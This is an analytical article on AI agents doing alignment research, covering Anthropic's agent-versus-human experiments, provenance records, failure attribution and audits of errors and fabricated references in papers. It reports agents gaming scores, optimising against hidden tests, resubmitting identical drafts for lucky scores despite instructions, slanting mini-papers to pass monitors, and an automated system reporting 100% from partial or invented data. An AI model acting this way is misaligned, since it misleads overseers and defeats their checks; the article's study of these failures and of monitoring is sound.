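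In the August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 also spent about 60 hours creating training data for a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same audit used to score it, while Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also developed its solution directly on the large model, so this result doesn't show whether methods discovered on small models work on large ones.

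### Thirty human ideas

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Anthropic's team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

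The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The seven included sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The table includes human ideas that failed the check on general abilities, which favors the humans.

| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by best human idea | Gap closed by best AI method |
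|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The agents outperformed the humans on all seven, but the size of their lead appears different depending on which results are compared. On deception, a chart in Anthropic's summary compares 85%, the average of the agents' best results over several runs, with 20%, the average of the six human ideas. This sets the best of many AI attempts against a typical human one. Comparing the best from each side gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the humans, a lead of 14 points instead of 65.

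Even the smaller lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure. If all methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would look about 13 points better than it was, and the best of six about 6 points better. The agents would then lead by about 7 points through luck alone. Averaging the winners of several runs doesn't remove this bias, because each winner was chosen for its high score.

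The most serious unfairness is that the humans couldn't revise their ideas. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could see the result and try again half an hour later, whereas a researcher whose method failed on one got a zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, which under this scoring rule means each failed to improve at least one benchmark. Some might have needed only a small correction.

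On deception, five agents working in parallel took 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea. That is nearly 50 agent-hours, compared with at most eight human hours. Across the seven failures, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours. Their advantage therefore came from making many attempts, and it doesn't necessarily mean that any one of their ideas was better than a good researcher's.

However, those attempts were cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of computing for training. One human idea could cost up to $1,200. An organisation that wants a better score on these benchmarks has little reason to care whether the comparison was fair.

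Chen and colleagues make most of these criticisms themselves. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't iterate, and they acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time, resources and incentive, might have produced stronger ideas. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

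A fairer comparison would let people see their scores and keep working, or would count only each agent's first method. The agents might well win the first kind of comparison. In Sherburn's TasteVal, the best model used its experiments more efficiently than the best human experts on problems with clear scores. But neither of Anthropic's experiments shows how large the agents' lead would be.

### What a human idea added

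The August experiment also compared the 30 runs that started from a human idea with the 30 that didn't, to test how much the human ideas contributed to the scores. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it. They could abandon it if, after a fair try, something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

The comparison suggests that the agents would have done about as well without the human proposals. If a person's contribution is measured by how much worse the result would be without them, the proposals contributed little or nothing to the final score. Someone reading the log of a run that started from a human proposal would still give the proposer some of the credit.

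The estimate is not very precise. If results for the same failure had a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison of 30 runs of each kind would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 points, so a modest benefit or harm from the human ideas could go unnoticed. One failure, power seeking, had only one run of each kind.

A further test by Chen and colleagues helps explain the result. They ran 21 teams of five agents on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one shared idea, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas tried a wider variety of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, all the teams had settled mostly on one family of methods. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

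So the human ideas changed the search's starting point but had little effect on its outcome. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method shared a core approach, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. They also built on some of the same published papers. Giving agents an idea they can find in the literature will add little.

Both groups also had a survey of earlier research, so the comparison can't show how much that research helped. In one test on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap with such a survey and 21% without one. This is at most weak evidence that the survey helped, because there was only one run of each kind and, where runs were repeated, their results differed by more than this.

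Humans also chose what to measure, and the comparison held that choice constant. In a separate experiment on a larger model, agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but broke this rule, and the best method that passed closed 22%. Without the rule, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful, but the model would have been less useful. Whoever thought of the rule had a large effect on the final product, but counting ideas or lines of code would not measure that contribution.

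In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. These agents scored 0.97, while a second team without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score of 0.23. This seems at first to contradict the finding about human ideas, but giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance made them do much worse.

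Perhaps vague directions help by leading agents to try different approaches, while a specific proposal commits them to one that may not work. But the two experiments also used different models and problems, and only the August agents started with a shared survey of the literature. The April result comes from one team of each kind, so it could be partly due to chance.

Other research suggests that human direction matters more when the task is less well defined. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing agents to create new benchmarks and found that the people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the August result, because Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks before their agents started. Their seeding experiment therefore left out the part of the work in which *Aligning Autoresearch* found human ideas most useful.

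*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested agents on 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them research context comparable to what the human researchers had. Across 456 runs, the agents often failed to make the same key decisions as the researchers. We therefore can't assume that an agent working without the researchers would have made the same choices. But different choices may be just as good, so this doesn't show that the papers would have been worse without the humans.

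### Problems that come with a score

Both of Anthropic's experiments needed a problem on which a computer could score hundreds of attempts without human judgment. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason, and says the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

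Researchers can calculate a PGR only if they know the correct answers. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to imitate people training a system that knows more than they do, and in that situation nobody has those answers. The agents in April could discard hundreds of failed methods because they had a scorer to identify the failures. Someone who used the agents' methods on a superhuman system would have to trust that they still worked, with no score to confirm it.

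Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help with work that can't be scored against known answers. Such a method could, for example, train a model to judge how well someone has planned a research project, even if the human judgements used in training were unreliable. This depends on methods developed on tasks with known answers also working on tasks without them. The evidence so far is a good result on mathematics, a mediocre one on coding, and no clear gain on a production model.

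Choosing a score that measures what researchers want to know is also difficult. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of agent experiments at the organisation Arcadia Impact. It reports that agents given a number to improve often misunderstood the spirit of the task. Sometimes they cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Three case studies can't show how common this behaviour is, but agents did the same in Wen and colleagues' experiment, even though the team had put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game.

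Some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have nothing to work with in those cases. Someone would first have to notice the failure, decide what counts as an instance of it, and design a test. The human researchers in the August experiment didn't have to do this either. They proposed methods for failures that Anthropic had already defined, so neither they nor the agents were doing conceptual research.

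## Records of who did what, and tracing errors through them

In Anthropic's experiments, people and agents worked separately, so it was clear whose method got which score. In ordinary research they work on the same proof or code, and telling their contributions apart afterwards requires a provenance record, a log of which person or AI produced each part of the work and from what inputs.

### What a record has to hold

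A published paper is a poor substitute for such a log. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that methods sections often omit detailed parameters that an AI agent would need to replicate a result. It proposes publishing research in layers that hold the reasoning, the code, the evidence and the path the agent took. Someone tracing an error needs the path, because the other three describe only the finished work. *Traxia* (2026), a proposed publishing system for AI agents, would require agents to disclose traces of their work because programming mistakes can rarely be detected from the published record alone.

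For tracing errors and contributions, a record needs at least the following.

| What the record holds | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Whether the AI introduced an idea or a person asked for it |
| Model name, version and settings | Whether the same model would do the same thing again |
| The AI's original output and every later edit | Who changed a claim, and when |
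| Decisions, including rejected options | Who chose a metric or method, and over what alternatives |
| Versions of the data and code | Which files produced a number |
| Who approved each step, and what they checked | How an error got through |

Inputs are easy to overlook when several agents work together, because each agent may see only part of the conversation. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tests on TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs that includes the context each agent saw at each step. Without that context, a reader can't tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it.

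Who controls the log also matters. *Symposium* (2026), a framework for small scientific communities that use AI agents, keeps the community's history separate from the agents. This separation is useful because a team may replace its agents every few months and still need the history, and because an agent that could rewrite the log could hide its mistakes.

### A false lemma

Suppose a team wants to know how many of an AI agent's harmful actions would get past two monitors. Tests show each monitor misses at most 10% of these actions. The team's record has five entries.

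| Date | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Researcher | Gives a model both test results and asks for the tightest bound it can prove |
| 3 March | Model | Proposes a lemma: at most 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful actions get past both monitors |
| 3 March | Researcher | Tidies the notation and approves the lemma after three minutes |
| 5 March | Second model | Uses the lemma to prove a theorem about a whole deployment |
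| 9 March | Colleague | Checks the theorem's proof, taking the lemma as given, and approves it |

In a new test in June, 7% of harmful actions get past both monitors. The lemma is false, because multiplying the two rates only works if the monitors' mistakes are independent. If both miss the same actions, as many as 10% can get through, so the team should have allowed for 100 misses per 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10.

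To find the source of the error, the team works backwards from the theorem. The theorem follows from the lemma, so the second model's reasoning was valid. The lemma doesn't follow from the test results, and it first appears in the first model's output. The team can then list every other result that relies on the lemma, which is probably more urgent than deciding whom to blame.

Small differences in the record would change who or what introduced the error. If the researcher's prompt had stated that the monitors fail independently, the model would have reasoned correctly from a false premise. If the model had included the condition and the researcher had deleted it while editing, the published lemma would look the same, but the mistake would be the researcher's. A label such as "lemma suggested by AI" would be true in all three cases.

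In the original version, the model introduced the error, but the researcher and the colleague also caused it, since a proper check by either would have kept it out of the paper. Accountability is a separate matter. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) argue that authors are accountable for everything in a mathematics paper and that only humans can take on this responsibility. They therefore list only humans as authors, even where the AI's contribution would traditionally have earned co-authorship. By that standard, the people who signed the team's paper are accountable for the lemma regardless of who wrote it.

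The record makes some tests possible, though it can't show whether the researcher would have made the same mistake alone. The team could give the original question to several researchers without AI and count how many multiply the two rates. It could also send the same prompt to the same model twenty times. If the false lemma came back only once, the team was probably unlucky, but if it came back eighteen times, the team should recheck everything it took from the model about combined probabilities. Both tests need the exact prompt, and the second also needs the same model version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

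### Frozen descriptions and traceable numbers

Some groups of AI agents already have to keep strict records. In the August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues made every agent write a "mini-paper" before it trained a model, explaining why the method should work, citing at least five earlier works, and specifying the training objective, data and settings. The system then froze the text under a permanent identifier and published it word for word beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew the outcome.

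Two AI monitors reviewed each method before training. One checked the code for rule violations, such as using benchmark data. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. If the agent edited the code after approval, the method needed approval again, and the scorer accepted only approved code.

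The agents' records link a description, a piece of code and a score more closely than most human research does. They also let researchers trace ideas to their origins. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from one 2023 paper, so some of the credit for them belongs to that paper.

Even with freezing, an agent can still tailor each new method to the benchmarks, because by its hundredth mini-paper it has seen the scores of many earlier methods. Agents also write the mini-papers to satisfy a reviewer. One planned to stress that its training data was "genuinely generic", although it had modelled the data on a benchmark. A later monitor caught such cases by reading the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. They would have been easy to miss in a record of only the papers and the code.

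A larger project applied the same idea to individual numbers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open models. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested.

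The ledger protects against numbers that an agent invented or miscopied, but it can't show that the file measured the right thing. In one submission, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A ledger would accurately link the resulting score to its file, and recalculating the score would confirm it. In another case, agents plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was actually thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it gets too many requests.

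The ledger is even less able to catch errors of interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect, an error that can occur even when every number is correct.

Other records cover how research is reviewed. MoltJournal is a preprint server where AI agents submit and review papers. It keeps a public log of every submission, review and decision, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. Someone who later finds an error in a paper can use such a log to see which reviewers approved it and what they had looked at.

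### Cards for AI-assisted mathematics

Most research isn't done inside a system that logs everything, so people have to write the record themselves. Feng and colleagues propose a human-AI interaction card, a short summary that lists the main exchanges in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. They also grade each result by who supplied the core mathematics. Level H means mainly humans supplied it, with minor or auxiliary help from AI. Level C means both contributed something essential, and level A means the AI produced the core without essential human intervention. They grade the result's importance separately, on a scale from 0 to 4.

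One of their cards covers a paper on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no direct links between them. A Gemini model proved a first inequality. The mathematicians then posed a harder question, and Aletheia, DeepMind's mathematics agent, produced an outline of a proof and several key ideas. The mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts. Feng and colleagues graded the paper C2, a publishable collaboration.

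The same card shows why software should record model versions automatically. It credits the first inequality to Gemini 3 Deep Think, but elsewhere in the paper Feng and colleagues write that the mathematicians used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The discrepancy doesn't affect the mathematics, but a reader trying to repeat the query wouldn't know which model to use.

The levels also don't measure causal contribution. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, Feng and colleagues would grade the result H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. If a party's contribution is instead defined as whatever would be missing without it, the AI's contribution in such a case could be the entire paper. Both views are reasonable, but a reader who treats the levels as a measure of uplift will underestimate the AI's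 effect in those cases.

Cards also cover only projects that worked. When DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of its answers. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but missed the point of the question, and only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. One of the successes led to a paper whose card records only a correct solution. The model dates from November 2025, so its 6.5% success rate is no guide to current systems. But people need records of failures as well as successes to calculate any system's success rate and judge how far to trust its next answer.

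When people write a card about their own work, its accuracy also depends on their honesty. Feng and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their AI did, and that mathematicians can attract publicity by doing the same. In other settings, people may be tempted not to disclose AI use. For levels C and A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs, which would let outsiders check the card.

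### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Even a complete record is useful only if someone can understand it. Researchers at Arcadia Impact studied how well people could follow what AI agents had done. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked on one alignment task for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pull requests (proposed changes, each with a hypothesis and a result). A hidden test scored the pull requests, and a leaderboard ranked them. The agents sometimes gamed their scores.

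Reading the logs takes a long time, and it gets harder as a run goes on because the agents increasingly use their own jargon. A title from late in one run began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The researchers could ask another AI to search them, but they suspect that people who already have an impression of a run will ask it to look for what they expect to find.

Their best tool so far is the check-in. They copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A judge model then compares the answer and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted. A score of 0 means the agent cares only about the measurement, and 100 means it is pursuing the intended outcome.

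In the first case study, agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Drops in the check-in scores led the team to discover otherwise. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had given up on the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky score. It said openly in its check-in that it was doing this because the leaderboard counted each agent's best result. The misconduct didn't ruin the run, but without the check-in scores, the researcher's report would have been recorded as accurate.

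The second task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked, which made this the most successful of the three runs. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new agents also built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

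The third task was the most open-ended. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it. They kept doing this even after the researchers told them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft. The team suspects that deciding the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, by suggesting that the researchers didn't much care about the truth.

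The researcher dismissed a repeat of the third run as equally worthless, but this time overlooked good work. Check-ins showed that, after a restart cleared its context, one agent had stopped resubmitting drafts and started collecting and analysing posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

The researchers' impressions were therefore wrong in both directions, about misconduct in one run and real work in another. The team chose these cases as illustrations, so they may not be typical. But the researchers had set the tasks and were looking at the logs, so someone with less time or knowledge would probably do worse.

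The main objection to check-ins is that an agent's answer to a direct question is weak evidence. An agent may lie, as the team acknowledges, or give the answer it thinks the questioner wants. Asking about the competition also hints at what the researchers suspect. The team questions a copy of the agent, so the hint can't change how the original behaves, but it can change the copy's answer. The hundreds of submissions are better evidence because they record what the agents did.

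In these cases, the researchers used the check-ins mainly to decide where to look, then confirmed what had happened by reading the submissions. This is a sensible use of weak evidence as long as people also read some submissions from periods with high check-in scores. Otherwise they will miss any agent that misbehaves but gives good answers in its check-ins. Another proposal is to make agents submit written instructions for a separate agent to carry out. Instructions would score well only if they were clear enough for that agent to follow, and people could read them too.

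### Asking a model which step failed

Researchers have also tried to automate the tracing. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the task and Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents.

They call an error in a failed run decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If there are several decisive errors, they treat the earliest as the cause.

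Three experts read and labelled the logs in a total of 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The best automated method of 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Models have improved considerably since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

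| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

Judging from the percentages, the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. A score of 36% on 28 logs has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the ranking on long logs isn't very reliable. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. Still, the best method in 2025 found the right step in under 9% of the long logs, so most of the improvement is probably real.

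An approximate location can also help a person who will read the log anyway. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that examined one step at a time found the exact step with the error in 27% of Who&When logs and came within three steps in 61%. That narrows the search a lot in a long log, but three steps either way can cover most of a nine-step log.

A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts to guess at causes. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already nearly saturated on the single-agent runs.

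However, inserted errors may be unusually easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the answer. It also examined a dataset that mixes inserted errors with mistakes that agents had made on their own. On that dataset, a simple classifier that read each turn without the rest of the log tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, so which system looked better depended on the proportion of each. Natural errors matter more for research, so near-perfect scores on inserted ones offer little reassurance.

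Treating the earliest decisive error as the cause makes sense for debugging, but it would distort a comparison between people and AI. In the example of the two monitors, correcting the model's lemma would have prevented the failure, and so would a proper check by the researcher or the colleague. All three errors are decisive, but the rule attributes the failure to the model because its error came first. Whenever one party proposes and the other approves, the rule will attribute every false proposal that gets through to the proposer, whether that is the AI or the human.

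All of these methods also start from a run that someone already knows has failed. The runs in Who&When tried to answer questions with known answers, so failures could be identified. A safety assessment with an error that nobody caught looks like a success, so nobody will ask a model to explain why it failed. Attribution can therefore show where errors come from only after people have found them.

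### Removing one contributor

Researchers can turn imagined replays into real experiments by repeating a project with one contributor removed. Suppose a team could run a project with every combination of contributors, and judges scored each run out of 100. The scores are invented.

| Who works on the project | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| AI alone | 20 |
| Researcher alone | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

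Removing the AI lowers the score from 90 to 40, so its contribution is 50 points. Removing the researcher instead lowers the score to 20, a contribution of 70. The two contributions add up to 120, more than the total score, because 30 of the 90 points depend on both the AI and the researcher and are counted twice.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total among the contributors without counting anything twice. Each contributor's share is the amount the score rises when that contributor is added to the ones before it, averaged over every possible order.

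| Order | Researcher adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher first | 40 | 50 |
| AI first | 70 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 35 |

The shares now add up to 90. Each contributor gets the score it would achieve alone plus half of the 30 points they achieve only by working together.

Which method to use depends on the question. To learn whether AI helped, we need to know how much worse the project would be without it, which is 50 points. The Shapley value of 35 is a fair share of the credit under certain rules, not a measure of that difference.

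Shapley values can't distinguish an error that AI assistance caused from one that would have happened without it. If an error needs both the AI's proposal and the researcher's approval, each is fully a cause, and each has a Shapley value of one half. If either would have made the same error alone, AI assistance added no error, but the AI's Shapley value is still one half.

The number of replays needed also grows quickly with the number of contributors. With n contributors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a project with one researcher and five agents has 64. Each combination needs several runs because results vary by chance. In the example with two contributors, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating the researcher's Shapley value to within 5 points takes about 12 runs of each of the three non-empty combinations, which means running the project 36 times.

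This kind of replay can be practical with agents. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they ran their agents with and without human ideas, and Arcadia's reruns suggest that repeated runs are similar enough for the comparison to be informative. A person can't repeat a project as if for the first time, so making the same comparison with people requires a trial.

### What a complete log would still miss

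A log captures only what happens inside the tools that keep it. A researcher might discuss a problem with a chatbot on a phone, or with a colleague who got an idea from one, and write down the argument a week later. The log will then show a human typing an original paragraph. A company may be able to log every conversation people have with an AI there, but it can't log what they remember from those conversations.

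Influence can also come from before a project began, since researchers read AI-written posts and models learn from researchers' papers. A project's logs can show that a model opened a paper, but not that it learned from the paper in training. For example, when Aletheia solved four Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions, Feng and colleagues searched the logs of its reasoning to check that it hadn't looked the solutions up. They found no sign that it had, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

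Arcadia's third task had the same difficulty because it was about whether researchers had picked up opinions from Claude. For their main evidence, the agents calculated how much of a popular safety-testing tool's code Claude had written. That figure can come straight from a log, but it is weak evidence of where the researchers' opinions came from.

A log also doesn't show whether an unflagged step was right. Suppose a record of 1,000 steps contains ten errors that reviewers flagged and corrected. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, there were about 12 or 13 to begin with, and two or three remain. If they catch only 20%, there were about 50, and 40 remain. The record looks the same in both cases, so someone has to measure how many errors the reviewers miss, either by rechecking a sample of the steps more carefully or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

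## Audits of finished research

The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to systematically recheck a sample of finished work, which researchers call an audit study. An audit study can show how often papers contain errors, but finding out whether AI caused them takes a more careful design.

### How an audit estimates an error rate

Auditors first need a sampling frame, the list of works they draw their sample from. If they draw at random from every paper a laboratory published in a year, the error rate they find estimates the rate for all of those papers. If they pick papers that someone already suspects, the rate will be higher and won't apply to other papers. Much alignment research appears as blog posts or stays inside companies, so compiling the list would be difficult.

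Auditors have to define an error before they start reading. Counting only mistakes that overturn the main conclusion keeps typing errors out of the total, but experts often disagree about how serious a mistake is. The auditors should be independent of the papers' authors and shouldn't know which papers involved AI. Two auditors should check some of the same papers to measure how often they agree.

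To learn whether AI adds errors, auditors need a comparison group of similar work done without it. They could use recent papers by people who avoid AI, but this would introduce a selection effect. Papers from before language models became common are another option, but research has changed in other ways since then.

The comparison also requires many papers. Suppose auditors find a serious error in 8 of 100 AI-assisted papers and in 5 of 100 others. Chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 8% and 5%, they would need about 1,050 papers in each group. At a day per paper, the audit would take one person more than eight years. Large audits therefore either use AI as the checker or look for something very simple.

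### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers drawn at random from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The model listed each paper's objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second pass by the same model removed the items it classified as false alarms. The check did not cover novelty, experimental design or writing quality.

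The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one mistake that the checker considered potentially substantive, meaning that it could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader.

Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision, the share of flagged mistakes that are real, by examining all 316 flags in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, or 83%. To measure its recall, the share of real mistakes it flags, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them.

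The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, so they weren't independent. Severity was harder to judge than correctness. The model labeled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the humans labeled 86, but only 62 got that label from both. The counts of substantive mistakes are therefore less reliable than the overall counts.

In Bianchi and colleagues' audit, the average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They didn't measure who had used AI, so their data can't show whether AI caused any of the rise. Longer appendices don't fully explain it, because mistakes also became more common in the first ten pages. Another possible cause is haste, since both authors and reviewers have been under growing pressure. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026.

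The older papers are useful as a baseline for human work. In an ICLR paper from 2020, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The paper came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so the mistake was almost certainly human, and it got through peer review. People made such mistakes without AI, so a similar one in an AI-assisted alignment paper was not necessarily caused by the AI. The check costs less than 50 cents per paper, so researchers could afford to repeat it on papers with good records of AI use.

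### References to papers that don't exist

A reference is much easier to check than a derivation, because the paper it names either exists or doesn't. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff checked the flagged references by hand. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, though at least three reviewers had read each paper.

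One paper contained 13 of the 100 fabricated references, and another cited an author called "Firstname Lastname". In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of the 100 as entirely invented and 27 as a mixture of real and false details. Only one person classified them, so the split is approximate.

In this audit, GPTZero counted a reference only if it contained a kind of mistake that language models often make and people rarely do, and excluded misspellings and dead links. This is a reasonable way to find AI errors, but it assumes that AI made the errors it finds. GPTZero didn't publish the result of the same scan on papers from before ChatGPT, which would have shown how often people make mistakes that fit the definition.

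A fabricated reference doesn't show that the research is wrong. The NeurIPS board made this point in a statement to Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board suggested that an author might give a language model a partial description of a real paper and ask it to format the reference. Something like this seems to have happened at least once, since one team whose paper was on the list replied with the real reference they had meant to include. The false references do show that nobody checked those lines carefully, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper.

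Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, had a much better comparison group, which was references from before language models were common. They tried to match 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers, to databases of published work. Some of the earlier references also failed to match, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess above that earlier failure rate as fabricated.

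The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the excess over the earlier rate had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science. The researchers estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more fabricated references.

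The audit is strong evidence that AI caused most of the excess, because it is hard to think of another change since 2022 that would make authors cite papers that don't exist. But matching alone can't show which references AI invented. If 1% of references had failed to match before and 1.4% failed now, AI would probably account for about two in seven of the current failures, but nobody could tell which ones.

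Zhao and colleagues also measured how many of these errors went uncaught. About 79% of the fabricated references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Both figures are weak evidence about errors of reasoning, because arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, and a journal reviewer who skips the reference list may still read the methods carefully.

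### Flaws in research that AI did alone

Attribution is simplest when no human takes part. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from an idea to a written paper. The test used an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training.

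In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest a problem. They expected to catch systems peeking at the test answers but found none. However, three of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100%. The system had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

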